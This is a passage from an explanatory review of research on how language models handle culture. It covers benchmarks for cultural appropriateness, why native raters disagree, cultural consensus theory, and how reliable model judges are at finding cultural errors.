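SocialCC also treats nationality as a guide to a person's values. Wu and colleagues used World Values Survey questions on which more than 80% of a country's respondents agreed, but up to a fifth may have disagreed. Mary might be happy to work on King's Day in exchange for another day off. The model could find out by asking her, but the test rewards it for relying on what most Dutch people think.

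### Choosing a suitable style

Wording an apology is a separate problem from recognizing that one is needed. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) isolates the wording by using five replies with the same content but different styles. In one conversation, someone who failed an exam tells a friend about the better study routine that resulted. In the proud version, the speaker calls the routine superior and predicts success in every future exam, while in the humble one, the speaker says that failing was a reminder to work harder.

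The benchmark combines six situations, such as giving criticism or offering food, with eight relationships, such as boss and employee or husband and wife. This makes 48 conversations. Three people from each of eight countries chose the most suitable reply to each, and the researchers turned their choices into a range:

accepted range = average choice ± 0.674 × standard deviation

If choices followed a normal distribution, this would cover the middle half of them. Each model is told the country and picks one of the five replies. Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 64% correct for the United States and the Netherlands but 49% for India.

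These percentages are hard to interpret because the width of the range affects the chance of guessing correctly. Havaldar and colleagues give an example range of 1.25 to 2.67. After rounding, replies 1, 2 and 3 all count as correct, so a random choice would succeed 60% of the time. If all three annotators had picked the same reply, a random choice would succeed only 20% of the time. A low score for a country may therefore mean that its annotators agreed more, rather than that models understand its style less well. With 48 conversations per country, a single model's score also has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way.

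Still, the Indian annotators favoured more gratitude at work than within the family, so knowing a user's country is not enough to choose a style.

The prompt states both the country and the relationship, so the test does not show whether a model would infer either one. It also has models choose a reply rather than write one.

### Keeping track of what the user has said

*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a more familiar use of chatbots, in which a person wants practical help and reveals the details gradually. GPT-5 mini plays users from 58 groups in ten parts of East and Southeast Asia. The tested model sees only the user's messages, while the judge also sees a list of taboos, safety rules and success criteria.

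One user is a Malaysian Chinese father preparing to negotiate with a hotel over space for a tea ceremony before a wedding. He first asks what to get in writing. Later he mentions ritual items, and then incense and an altar, which raise a fire safety problem. A good assistant has to revise its earlier advice to account for the fire risk.

The judge scores each conversation from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and records whether the model broke any rule on the hidden list. Each of the 18 models had 14,610 conversations, half in English and half in a local language. Their average score was 3.73, and they broke no rule in 81% of conversations. GPT-5 mini had the highest average score (4.28), while GPT-5.4 broke the fewest rules, with none broken in 91% of its conversations. Gemini models scored 0.10 to 0.25 points higher in local languages than in English, while DeepSeek V3.1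 scored lower.

Much of the score probably reflects general helpfulness. When Tan and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the hidden information, its average score rose by only 0.13 points and its share of clean conversations by 5.5 percentage points. In the wedding example, the success criteria include listing exact times and getting the terms in writing, which would be equally good advice for a wedding in France. The hidden list also includes recommending bribery, which is not specific to Malaysian Chinese weddings. A reply that leaves out the ritual cannot break a taboo about it, which is also a limitation of CCBench's avoid rate.

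GPT-5 mini was the judge, the simulated user and the highest-scoring model. Its scores were within one point of the human consensus 90.1% of the time, slightly better than the 87.5% agreement between individual raters. But this is a generous standard on a five-point scale, because a judge that gave every conversation a 4 would meet it whenever the human score was 3, 4 or 5.

A single score for a whole conversation also doesn't show when a model went wrong. *CulSTAR* (Zheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to conversations of up to 20 turns and checks each cultural requirement at every turn where it applies. The paper defines cultural drift as weakening, replacing or contradicting a requirement that still applies. In English, three small models respected the requirements 58% to 67% of the time, but got through five applicable turns without violating a given requirement only 22%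 to 31% of the time.

Comparing these two measures can show whether the failures are random. Qwen3-8B respected requirements 66.6% of the time. If it were equally likely to fail at every turn, it would keep a requirement through all five turns only 13% of the time (0.666⁵), but it did so 30.5% of the time. Some requirements must therefore be much harder for it to keep than others, and a longer memory alone might not help with those.

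### Recognising when to ask

Sometimes a conversation doesn't contain the information a model needs to fit its answer to the person. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, argue that models need to recognise such cases and find out what they are missing. They imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate two pairs of friends. When a third pair arrives with a different shared past, the patterns the octopus has learned no longer work. It can cope only by noticing the difference, keeping the conversation going and learning quickly.

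Chatbots are in a similar position because there is no complete list of cultures to learn. Any combination of region, age, religion and occupation can form a group with its own habits, so even a very large training set will leave some out. Saha and colleagues therefore want to measure two abilities in addition to cultural knowledge. The first, variational awareness, is recognising that the answer depends on culture. The second is explaining what the model doesn't know and getting that information with as little effort from the user as possible.

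They propose measuring the first through entropy, which expresses how uncertain a model is among possible answers:

entropy = −sum of (probability × log₂ probability)

Suppose the question is "Which side do people keep when driving?" People drive on the right in about two-thirds of countries and on the left in the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.92. Once the user names a country, there is only one correct side, and the entropy should fall to zero. A model that is 95% sure of "right" before it knows the country has an entropy of only 0.29, so it is treating one common answer as universal. The proposed measure is the average fall:

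variational awareness = entropy with no country − average entropy with a country

Saha and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with only 25 questions and five countries. Naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty for 48% of the questions about India and the United States, but only 24% of those about Iran. High entropy may mean that a model lacks the relevant information, rather than that it has learned that customs differ. Closed models also do not always provide the probabilities needed to calculate entropy.

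They leave open how to test the second ability, and some existing tests would penalize it. In CCBench's question-only condition, the best reply to someone asking about tablets might include a question about when they eat or whether they fast. But the model gets only one turn, and the judge is told to lean towards failing a reply when it cannot confirm that the reply meets an item. CultureConverse is better suited because its simulated user can answer. The CulSTAR system that Zheng and colleagues trained can also choose to ask a question before answering, and it stores what the user has confirmed separately from what it has inferred. It performed better than the original models, but the overall results don't show how much its questions contributed.

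The 2,156 questions that Mor-Lan and colleagues wrote could provide a simpler test. Evaluators could ask a model questions such as "When does the tax year end?" and count how often it asks which country the user means or gives the dates for several. They would also need versions that state the country, to catch models that ask unnecessarily.

The answer to a good question should also be able to change the advice. If someone wants help apologising to a colleague, it is worth asking whether the colleague is also their boss, because that could change the whole draft. If the user has already said that both of them work in Toronto and dislike fuss, a question about Japanese office etiquette would delay the draft without improving it.

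## Disagreement among native raters

Many of the tests described so far treat native raters' labels as the truth. When raters disagree about an answer, researchers have to work out why before they can decide on its label. For example, some raters may object to a draft apology because they misread it, because the instructions were vague, because they are stricter than their colleagues, or because people of their age or region apologise differently.

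### How far raters agree

Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralis v0.1*, tested models that can interpret images. Each of their 6,448 prompts pairs a short text with a picture, such as "Should I gift this?" with a clock. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds almost the same as "attending a funeral", so a reply that encourages the gift is safe but culturally inappropriate. For a sample of the replies, three raters from the country or region judged safety and appropriateness separately. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, varied widely:

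| Raters | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh and Singapore | 0.91–1.00 |
| Korea, English prompts | above 0.9 |
| Korea, Korean prompts | about 0.5 |
| Taiwan, Pakistan and India | 0.35–0.65 |

Raters disagreed more on the Korean prompts than on the English ones. The language could explain the gap, perhaps because Korean conveys nuances of politeness that English does not, but the raters and the prompts also differed. An outside company recruited nine native speakers to rate the English prompts, and the median age of those who gave their age was 35. Nine of the paper's co-authors rated the Korean prompts. Eight of them were graduate students, and the group's median age was 27. The Korean set also included formal, casual and rewritten versions. Both groups would have to rate both sets to separate these causes.

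The near-perfect agreement in Bangladesh is also hard to interpret. Three volunteers rated everything after training on the same written standards. They may have agreed because the cases were clear, because they had learned to apply the standards the same way, or because they were similar people.

Agreement also depends on what raters have to do. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 readers from five African communities to judge 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes. The readers highlighted each passage that influenced their judgement, assigned it a category such as food or clothing, and said whether it felt connected to their community. For passages marked as connected, the average F1 between pairs of readers ranged from 0.36 in the Xichangana community of Mozambique to 0.47 among Hausa readers in Nigeria. Agreement on categories was higher,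 at 0.59 to 0.74.

Some of the disagreement is only about where a passage begins and ends. One reader might highlight the name of a dish and another the whole meal. More than one reader highlighted exactly the same words in only 17% of the 6,056 different connected passages. The figure rose to 27% when Ochieng and colleagues also counted passages that largely overlapped and had the same category.

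Agreement about faults varied even more. The three Hausa readers highlighted 169 different passages as not connected to their community, and at least two of them chose the same words in 54 (32%). The two AmaXhosa readers in South Africa highlighted 191 such passages but chose the same words in only 6 (3%). The Hausa group had more chances to overlap, with three pairs of readers rather than one, but that would explain only about a threefold difference. These results are a reason for caution about studies with one reader per text, such as the one by Bhagat and colleagues, because a second reader might have marked quite different faults.

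The same AmaXhosa readers agreed much more when they scored whole stories from 0 to 100. Their intraclass correlation was 0.63, meaning about 63% of the variation in scores came from differences between stories rather than between readers. The figure was 0.81 for Hausa readers but only 0.33 for Xichangana readers. The Xichangana readers did agree that the stories were poor, giving an average score of 24.5 with little variation from story to story. The intraclass correlation does not capture this agreement because it measures how consistently readers tell stories apart.

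Averaging several readers' scores makes the result more reliable:

reliability of the average = readers × ICC / (1 + (readers − 1) × ICC)

Here ICC is the intraclass correlation for a single reader. Averaging four readers' ratings raises the Xichangana figure from 0.33 to 0.66, and averaging six raises the figure for Luo readers in Kenya from 0.63 to 0.91. An average can therefore be reliable even when individual readers disagree a fair amount, provided the disagreement is mostly noise. If the disagreement comes from two groups with different customs, the average may describe neither group.

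### The same fault with different scores

For *CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), people in ten countries rated 3,637 AI-generated images of everyday scenes and explained any low scores. Three people rated each image, and their agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.32 for how well the image matched the prompt, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score.

The explanations show that some of these raters had noticed the same thing. Two of them objected that the porridge in an image of Chinese villagers celebrating the Laba Festival was not Laba porridge, but one gave the image 0 (no match with the prompt) and the other 0.5 (a partial match). Two Polish raters both complained that the dumplings in an image of a family meal were not pierogi, and their scores were also 0 and 0.5. If the raters had only had to judge whether the dish was right, each pair would have agreed.

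Other raters noticed different faults in the same image. When the prompt was about Sikh children learning religious texts in an Indian classroom, one rater thought the children looked foreign, while another objected that Sikh girls do not wear turbans. Two such raters might still give the same score, and alpha would treat this as full agreement. Whether it is high or low, alpha doesn't show if raters agree about what is wrong with an image, so researchers also need the raters' explanations.

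### Separating the causes

Each cause of disagreement tends to leave a different pattern, but a study has to collect the right information to see it:

| Cause | Typical sign | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater contradicts their own earlier answer | Repeat some items later, and include some with known answers |
| Unclear instructions | Raters' explanations show that they answered different questions | Revise the instructions and try them on new raters |
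| Different thresholds | Raters see the same fault, but one regularly scores lower | Have everyone rate the same items, or choose the better of two |
| Real group differences | Raters agree within a group but not between groups | Recruit several people per group and compare with random groups |

Asking raters the same question again helps because a rater who gives the same unpopular answer twice is probably not guessing. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) describes how the anthropologist James Boster asked Aguaruna people in the Amazon to name the manioc varieties growing in gardens, then later repeated the test. The people who agreed most with others also agreed most with their own earlier answers, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from people who did not know the names and were guessing.

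Instructions can be unclear even when the categories seem simple. The Pluralis raters found many replies hard to judge because the replies contained factual mistakes, misidentified the picture or made little sense. If a model mistakes a clock in the picture for a dinner plate and recommends it as a gift, one rater may call the reply inappropriate while another may consider it an ordinary factual error, even if both hold the same views about clocks.

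To deal with this problem, Ochieng and colleagues had their readers practise on 20 stories for a week and then discuss their disagreements before the main study. After the main study, each community met again to go through the stories on which its readers had disagreed, and the readers could keep or revise their interpretations. This helps to separate errors, where a reader says "I missed that", from genuine disagreement, where a reader understands the objection but keeps the original view. Readers have to rate the stories independently before discussing them, as in the workshops on AI-generated images.

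Differences in raters' thresholds are easier to deal with. If one rater's scores are always half a point lower than everyone else's, researchers can subtract each rater's average before comparing scores. They can also ask raters which of two replies fits better, so that general strictness doesn't matter. But if all the strict raters are over 60, their strictness may reflect what older people expect, and adjusting for it would remove that information.

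Nayak and colleagues compared ratings by gender and age. On images that both men and women had rated, men's average score for matching the prompt was 0.74 and women's was 0.72. The gap was larger for age, with averages of 0.75 for raters aged 18 to 24, 0.74 for those aged 25 to 44, and 0.68 for those aged 45 or over. In Chile, the youngest group averaged 0.77 and the oldest 0.45. When they split the ratings at random, the gap was only 0.01, so they concluded that age matters.

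The comparison is too lenient because it randomly splits ratings rather than people. A random split puts some of an unusually strict rater's ratings in each half, so the effect mostly cancels out, whereas a split by age puts all of that person's ratings in one group. Chile had 35 raters with an average age of 31, so probably only a few were 45 or over, and one or two strict people could have produced much of the gap. A better test would randomly assign people, with all their ratings, to groups of the same sizes many times and count how often a gap as large as the real one appears.

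Differences of region, class and religion are harder to study because few projects recruit enough raters from each group to compare. The Hindi and Tamil raters for Pluralis in India were all Hindu, so high agreement among them about a reply on a religious festival would be little evidence of how Muslims or Christians would see it. The four raters for Indian English were two Muslims, a Hindu and a Catholic. If they disagreed more than the Hindi and Tamil raters, the cause could be religion, region or, with only four people, individual temperament.

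### Who counts as a native rater

Nayak and colleagues use one of the stricter definitions of a native rater. Their raters had to be born in the country, be nationals of it, have spent most of their first 18 years there and still live there. They dropped the residence requirement for China so they could find enough raters. A person from Japan who now works in Toronto would fail that requirement, even though they may have a lot of experience with Japanese customs, such as how to apologise to an older colleague.

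Yet this strict test can admit people who know little about a given custom. One prompt asked for a traditional ceremony in KwaZulu-Natal. A South African who grew up in Cape Town and has never attended a Zulu ceremony would meet all four conditions. Ochieng and colleagues chose people who identified with a particular community, had lived in its region and regularly used its language. Such criteria seem more relevant than nationality for judging an image of a Zulu ceremony.

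How researchers recruit raters narrows the group further. Nayak and colleagues used Prolific, a website where people complete studies for pay, so they reached only people who were online and had signed up. In nine of the ten countries, the raters' average age was between 31 and 38. Parrish and colleagues required raters to be fully bilingual in English and the local language, as well as to have relevant work experience, which rules out most people in India. Ochieng and colleagues recruited through local collaborators and community networks, and none of their readers was older than 44.

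University recruitment also favours certain groups. Most raters for the Korean-language prompts were graduate students in Seoul or Daejeon. They may be very good at judging how students speak to professors, but they probably have less experience of managing staff or arranging a child's wedding. A panel of people in their twenties would include many who could have sent the apology to an older colleague but hardly anyone who could have received it.

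The study's Singaporean raters were Malay and Tamil speakers. It had no group of Chinese Singaporeans, who make up about three-quarters of the country's citizens. This gap matters because the test's main example is a Chinese taboo about clocks. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that the labels carry the biases of the groups they recruited.

Narrow recruitment can also make a study look better than it is. Three friends who studied together will probably agree more than three strangers of different ages, religions and regions, so a researcher who hires the friends will report a higher alpha. Nayak and colleagues hired 25 to 83 people per country, accepting that this variety would lower agreement. However, similar backgrounds do not guarantee agreement, since the Korean students and researchers agreed less than the people the outside company recruited.

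Readers could judge these trade-offs more easily if every study reported how it found its raters and what they had in common, but there can be good reasons to leave this out. The Bangladeshi team collected no demographic data because three volunteers who rated material about self-harm and sexual violence might have been easy to identify. As a result, readers can't check whether the volunteers' agreement reflects a shared religion or social class.

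### Combining ten answers

Suppose ten Japanese raters read a draft apology built around *mōshiwake arimasen deshita*. Six say that it fits the situation, and four say that it is too formal for a minor mistake. There are several ways to turn their answers into a label:

| Rule | Label | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Fits | The four objections |
| Unanimity | None, so researchers drop the draft | The whole item |
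| Keeping the distribution | 60% fits, 40% too formal | A single right answer |

Majority vote is simple, and Parrish and colleagues used it for Pluralis, but it treats a 6–4 split the same as a 10–0 split. The result also depends heavily on which raters are available. Of the 120 ways to choose three of the ten raters, 40 include at least two of the four who think the draft is too formal, so a study with three raters would reverse the label one time in three.

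Requiring raters to be unanimous avoids recording a narrow majority as certain. For this draft, only 24 of the 120 possible groups of three raters would agree completely, and four of those 24 would reject it. A dataset with this requirement would usually leave the draft out and would occasionally include it with the minority's label. Like CulturalBench's rule that four of five people must agree, the requirement mostly keeps questions on which nearly everyone thinks alike.

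If researchers keep the distribution, they can score a model judge by how closely its estimate matches the raters' split:

error = (predicted share − actual share)²

A judge that is certain the draft fits has an error of (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. One that is certain it is too formal has an error of 0.36, and one that predicts that 60% of raters will say it fits has an error of 0. Under majority vote, the first judge would count as completely right and the second as completely wrong.

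A distribution of ratings is still only an estimate. With ten raters and a 6–4 split, the true share of people who think the draft fits could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Asking raters how confident they are would also help, because the split doesn't show whether they were sure of their answers or all found it a close call.

Which four raters objected matters most to the person who has to send the apology. If they are the four who work in small, informal companies, and the user does too, the minority's answer is the useful one. The best reply might offer a less formal version or ask what the user's office is like. Parrish and colleagues want later versions of their test to model appropriateness as a distribution and to sample communities within each country, which would make such patterns easier to find.

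Majority vote works better for thin errors. The meaning of *otsukaresama deshita* doesn't depend on where a rater works, so if raters disagree about whether it means "I am sorry", some of them are mistaken. The majority can still be wrong if most raters don't know the answer.

### Estimating who knows the answers

Anthropologists in the field often don't know the right answers or which people are well informed. Cultural consensus theory, which Romney and colleagues introduced in 1986, estimates both from the pattern of agreement among people's answers. The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* compares this to reconstructing a test's lost answer key from the answers of the people who know most.

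The theory makes three assumptions. The same answer key applies to everyone, people answer independently of one another, and each person has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question. That chance is the person's competence, a number between 0 and 1. Someone who does not know the answer guesses at random:

chance of a correct answer = competence + (1 − competence) / number of options

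With a competence of 0.7 and five options, the chance is 0.7 + 0.3 / 5, or 0.76.

Two people who both know an answer will always match. If at least one of them is guessing, they match only by chance, which for two options means half the time. The share of matching answers is therefore:

match rate = competence 1 × competence 2 + (1 − competence 1 × competence 2) / 2

Rearranging gives a simple rule for true-or-false questions:

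competence 1 × competence 2 = 2 × match rate − 1

Suppose Aya, Kenji and Mika answer a long list of true-or-false questions about Japanese office etiquette, and nobody has an answer key:

| Pair | Match rate | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| Aya and Kenji | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Aya and Mika | 0.725 | 0.45 |
| Kenji and Mika | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Multiplying Aya's two products and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Kenji's is 0.72 / 0.9, or 0.8, and Mika's is 0.45 / 0.9, or 0.5.

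The next step is to give more weight to raters who know more. Aya answers correctly 95% of the time, including lucky guesses, so the odds that she is right are 19 to 1. The odds are 9 to 1 for Kenji and 3 to 1 for Mika. If Aya says "true" and the others say "false", the odds favor "false" by 9 × 3 = 27 to 19, which makes it about 59% likely. If Kenji knew only as much as Mika, the odds would favor Aya's answer by 19 to 3 × 3 = 9, even though two people disagreed with her.

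Weighting raters by competence can decisively reverse a 6–4 vote. If the four raters in the minority each have a competence of 0.8 and the other six each have 0.3, the odds favour the minority's answer by about 160 to 1. This would be a good reason to trust the four about the meaning of *otsukaresama deshita*, but not about whether a draft is too formal, because all ten raters may know the customs of their own offices equally well.

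Romney and colleagues report good results from the method with as few as four informants on familiar subjects. The raters need to answer separately, because discussing the questions first makes their answers match more often, which inflates the formula's estimate of their knowledge. The questions should also cover a single subject, since someone may know a lot about office etiquette and very little about funerals.

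### One culture or two

With three people, the calculation uses three match rates to find three competences, leaving no information to check the assumptions. With more people, researchers can test whether one answer key is enough.

They put the products for all the pairs in a square table. If everyone shares an answer key, a single list of competences should reproduce the whole table, apart from chance variation. Factor analysis finds the list that comes closest, then a second pattern that explains as much as possible of what remains. Each pattern's eigenvalue measures how much of the table it accounts for. A common rule of thumb is that the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, and nobody should have a negative competence. Otherwise, the raters may come from different cultures, or the questions may not concern shared knowledge.

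This test can miss a minority. Suppose that six of ten raters work in traditional companies and four in informal ones, and that each has a competence of 0.8 in the customs of their own kind of company. Two people from the same group then have a product of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. What happens between the groups depends on how many questions have the same right answer in both:

| Questions with the same answer in both groups | Product between groups | First two eigenvalues | Ratio |
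|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0 | 3.84 and 2.56 | 1.5 |
| Three-quarters | 0.32 | 4.89 and 1.51 | 3.2 |

In the first case, the ratio is far below three, so the test correctly shows that one answer key is not enough. A researcher who ignored this result would give the four people from informal companies a competence score of zero.

In the second case, the data pass the test. The six get a competence of 0.75 and the four get 0.62, although all ten know their own group's customs equally well. The four score lower because the method compares their answers with a key that mostly reflects the larger group. It also gives their answers less weight, which makes the larger group even more dominant.

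Researchers can also detect the problem by checking how well the dissenting raters agree with one another. People who lack knowledge should agree poorly with everyone, including one another. If two people each have a competence of 0.62, the product should be about 0.38, but the agreement among these four implies a product of 0.64. Raters who disagree with the majority but agree closely among themselves probably have different customs. Researchers can only see this if they recruit several such people, because a single rater from an informal company would look like someone who was guessing.

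### Consensus among language models

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) used the theory to examine whether language models agree with one another the way people do. It compared the answers of people in ten countries with those of ten models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and several versions of Qwen, on 146 World Values Survey questions covering 12 topics. A typical prompt asked how someone from a given country would answer.

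Survey answers on a scale don't suit the matching formula for true-or-false questions. Pothugunta and Lalor used correlations between respondents instead, which resembles the informal version of the method that Weller (2007) describes in *Cultural consensus theory* as needing fewer assumptions. For each country and topic, they calculated a consensus answer for the people and another for the models. They then compared the two groups in two ways:

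consistency = share of questions on which the two consensus answers match after rounding

extra agreement = share of variation the first factor explains for models − the same share for people

A positive second number means that the models agree with one another more strongly than people do. Pothugunta and Lalor averaged the results separately for five countries with low ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five with higher diversity (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States):

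| Topic | Consistency, low diversity | Extra agreement, low diversity | Consistency, high diversity | Extra agreement, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.88 | 0.121 | 0.80 | 0.228 |
| Religious values | 0.80 | 0.176 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| Science and technology | 0.48 | 0.150 | 0.36 | 0.202 |
| Economic values | 0.32 | 0.082 | 0.28 | 0.139 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.36 | −0.305 | 0.44 | −0.031 |

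They call the pattern for corruption and religious values consensus inflation, because the models give the same consensus answers as people but agree on them more strongly than people do. For science and economic values they report a heterogeneity gap, where the models agree with one another on answers that often differ from people's and miss the variety of human opinion. For happiness in the less diverse countries they report a consensus gap, where the models don't match people's consensus and agree with one another less than people do.

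The extra agreement is hard to interpret because the rows of model data are not independent. Each country has 60 rows, which come from ten models that each answered under six prompts. GPT-4o will often give the same answer to six versions of a question, and this counts as agreement between six respondents. If a model's answers under different prompts had a correlation of 0.8, the 60 rows would contain about as much information as 12 independent ones (60 / (1 + 5 × 0.8)). Five of the ten models also belong to the Qwen family and may share training data. This dependence breaks the theory's assumption that people answer separately, and would tend to make the models' consensus look stronger.

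Pothugunta and Lalor partly address this by repeating the analysis for each prompt, with one row per model. This removes the duplicate rows but not the similarity between related models. The topic still mattered more than the wording in the repeated analysis.

The models and the people also had different tasks. Survey respondents reported their own views, while most of the prompts asked models to predict how someone from a country would answer. Sixty good predictions of a typical Japanese answer should be more alike than the answers of many Japanese people. It would be fairer to compare the models' predictions with Japanese people's predictions of what their compatriots would say.

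There may be no cultural consensus on happiness for the models to reproduce. The sample questions ask whether the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, income or shelter in the past year, or felt unsafe at home. The answers are facts about a household rather than shared knowledge. Romney and colleagues warned that their consensus model does not apply to every subject, and a poor fit can indicate that the questions do not concern shared knowledge.

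Some of the low consistency for science may come from the answer scale. The science questions have ten possible answers and the corruption questions have four, so an exact match is harder for science. If the people's consensus is 7.6 and the models' is 7.4, the answers round to 8 and 7 and count as a complete failure. Reporting the average distance between the two would show how often this happens.

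In a separate analysis, Pothugunta and Lalor estimated the competence of the models and the people together. People scored higher than any of the models on topics such as happiness, migration and social trust, but some models scored higher than the average person on other topics. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that this does not mean those models know the culture better. Competence here measures how closely someone follows the most common pattern of answers, so a model that always gave the typical answer for a country would score very highly.

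## Using language models as cultural judges

Native raters are slow and expensive to recruit, so many of the studies described so far used a language model to score the answers. The difficulty of scoring varies a lot. In MSQA, the judge receives the correct answer to a factual question and only has to check whether a reply contains it. Deciding whether a draft apology would suit an office in Osaka requires knowledge of the customs there, and the judge may have the same gaps in that knowledge as the model that wrote the draft.

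### Searching for errors without an answer key

*JuICE* (2026) tests judges that must supply the cultural knowledge themselves. Three models wrote 1,050 stories, creative ideas and pieces of advice for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. Another model then removed grammatical mistakes so that they would not dominate the results.

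The researchers recruited 44 native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. Two of them read each response separately, highlighted anything that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and explained why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same. The native speakers then checked one another's highlights and the models', and the researchers kept only those that both people accepted as errors, which left 7,470.

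The error categories adapt the dimensions from Qadri and colleagues' image workshops:

| Category | Type | Example | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit linguistic error | Thin | *Kacang kedelai* for "soy milk" | It means "soybeans" |
| Cultural inaccuracy | Thin | An environmental science degree at Universitas Gadjah Mada | The university has no such bachelor's degree |
| Implicit linguistic error | Thick | "Nailed It!" for Korean students facing an exam | A Korean phrase would encourage them more |
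| Incoherence | Thick | Making *klepon*, a snack, in an Indonesian educational garden | All the other activities concern farming |
| Specificity | Thick | "Religious activities" equated with *pengajian* | *Pengajian* is Islamic study, and Indonesia recognises six religions |
| Connotation | Thick | The scent of jasmine as a sign of peace | Indonesians associate it with death and spirits |
| Missingness | Thick | A soda in a Seoul sports bar during a big match | Football fans there usually drink beer |

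A story set in Bangladesh has a similar problem when a character sits in a coffee shop. Local readers would expect a roadside tea stall, even though the coffee shop isn't a factual error.

Ten models then acted as judges and searched the responses for errors. A judge gets credit if the passage it marks overlaps enough with one on the list:

overlap = words in both passages / words in either passage

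The threshold for credit is an overlap of 0.2. The jasmine error ("The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace") is nine words long, so a judge that marks only "harbinger of peace" has an overlap of 3/9, or 0.33, and gets credit. Marking only "jasmine" gives an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11, which is too low.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
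| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Among the six judges with the highest F1, recall was 0.38 to 0.69 for cultural inaccuracies but only 0.19 to 0.31 for missing context. Some of this gap could come from the scoring, because readers can't highlight missing words and may mark different places nearby instead. But recall for missing context was also low (0.10 to 0.31) when judges only had to classify a sentence as containing an error or not.

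Model judges are weakest at detecting missing context, the category closest to the generic answer and therefore the one that matters most for this kind of testing. The test may even overstate their ability, because a reply that would suit Lagos and Lyon equally well may contain no faulty passage, and a search for faulty passages would then miss it.

Accuracy is again a poor measure, because only about 18% of the sentences contained an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were both 85% accurate, but Gemini found 53% of the faulty sentences and Claude found only 24%.

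### What an F1 of 0.51 means

The paper gives no human score to compare with the best judge's F1 of 0.51, but a rough estimate from its other figures suggests that a single annotator would score lower. The annotators marked an average of 2.26 errors per response, and the second native speaker accepted about 76% of them, which leaves 1.7. The final list has 7.1 errors per response, so a single annotator found about 24% of them, or fewer if the 2.26 is for the pair. With a precision of 0.76, that gives an F1 of about 0.37.

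This doesn't make Gemini a better judge of culture than a native speaker. Models helped to build the list, and they proposed many small mistakes that people had overlooked but recognised when shown them. In the Bengali responses, Gemini 3 Pro proposed 9.5 errors per response, compared with the annotators' 2.9, and the people who checked Gemini's proposals agreed with 91% of them. The estimate does show, however, that 0.51 is not evidence that judges fall far short of a person at this task.

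Results on the errors that people found in the first round better show what judges miss. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall on these errors, at 0.48. The highest F1 was only 0.26, but that figure is misleading because flagging a real error that a model found first now counts as a false alarm. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, an F1 of 0.25 and a recall of 0.46 imply a precision of about 0.17, down from 0.46 on the full list, so more than 60% of its correct flags matched errors that only models had found at first.

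Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 also disappears on the human-found errors, where both have an F1 of 0.25. A Gemini model and a GPT model helped build the full list of errors, which may have given their successors an advantage on it. Gemini's F1 may instead drop more than Claude's because Gemini flags more passages.

It would help to know how many of the errors found by one native speaker a second would find independently. In Ochieng and colleagues' study, African readers chose exactly the same words for only 17% of passages. That task was different and its matching stricter, but the result suggests that a recall of 0.48 may not be much worse than a person's.

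Requiring both native speakers to agree makes the list more reliable, but it penalises a judge for flagging something only one of them would object to. About a quarter of the errors annotators marked failed the check, and a reader of another age or region might have recognised some of them as errors. Most annotators came from universities, and none of the ten Koreans was over 34.

Some of the listed errors are merely atypical. According to the explanation for the soda example, a fan could drink one, but it feels "slightly out of place". A character in Dhaka could likewise go to a coffee shop. If a developer trained a model to avoid everything on this list, its Korean football fans might all drink beer and its Bangladeshis might all sit at tea stalls. Each detail would be plausible, but together they would produce the loss of variety described earlier.

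Scores for different countries are not comparable either. The 14 judges averaged an F1 of 0.42 on Bengali responses and 0.21 on American ones. This does not necessarily mean that they know Bangladesh better, because the Bengali responses contained many explicit language mistakes, which are easier to find, while 70% of the errors that people found in the American responses were thick. Four judges built for Korean or Southeast Asian languages did no better than the strongest general models, even in those languages.

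The newest judges in the test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out in April 2026, so the absolute scores may already be out of date. The difference between thin and thick errors may last longer, since it appeared in all seven combinations of country and language.

### Better instructions and fact-checking

One possible remedy is to give the judge definitions of thick errors and some examples of each category. When the researchers did this with Gemma 4 31B, its recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39, but its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52, so F1 rose only from 0.431 to 0.441. That gain is smaller than the variation between differently worded prompts. Similar guidance slightly lowered F1 for two Gemini models, by 0.009 and 0.016.

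The guidance may still be worthwhile if a person reviews the flags. It raised the two Gemini models' recall for thick cultural errors by 10 to 12 percentage points, so the reviewer would see more of the real errors and could discard the false alarms. The choice of examples also matters, since Gemma's recall fell in four of the five thick categories when it was given only thin errors as examples.

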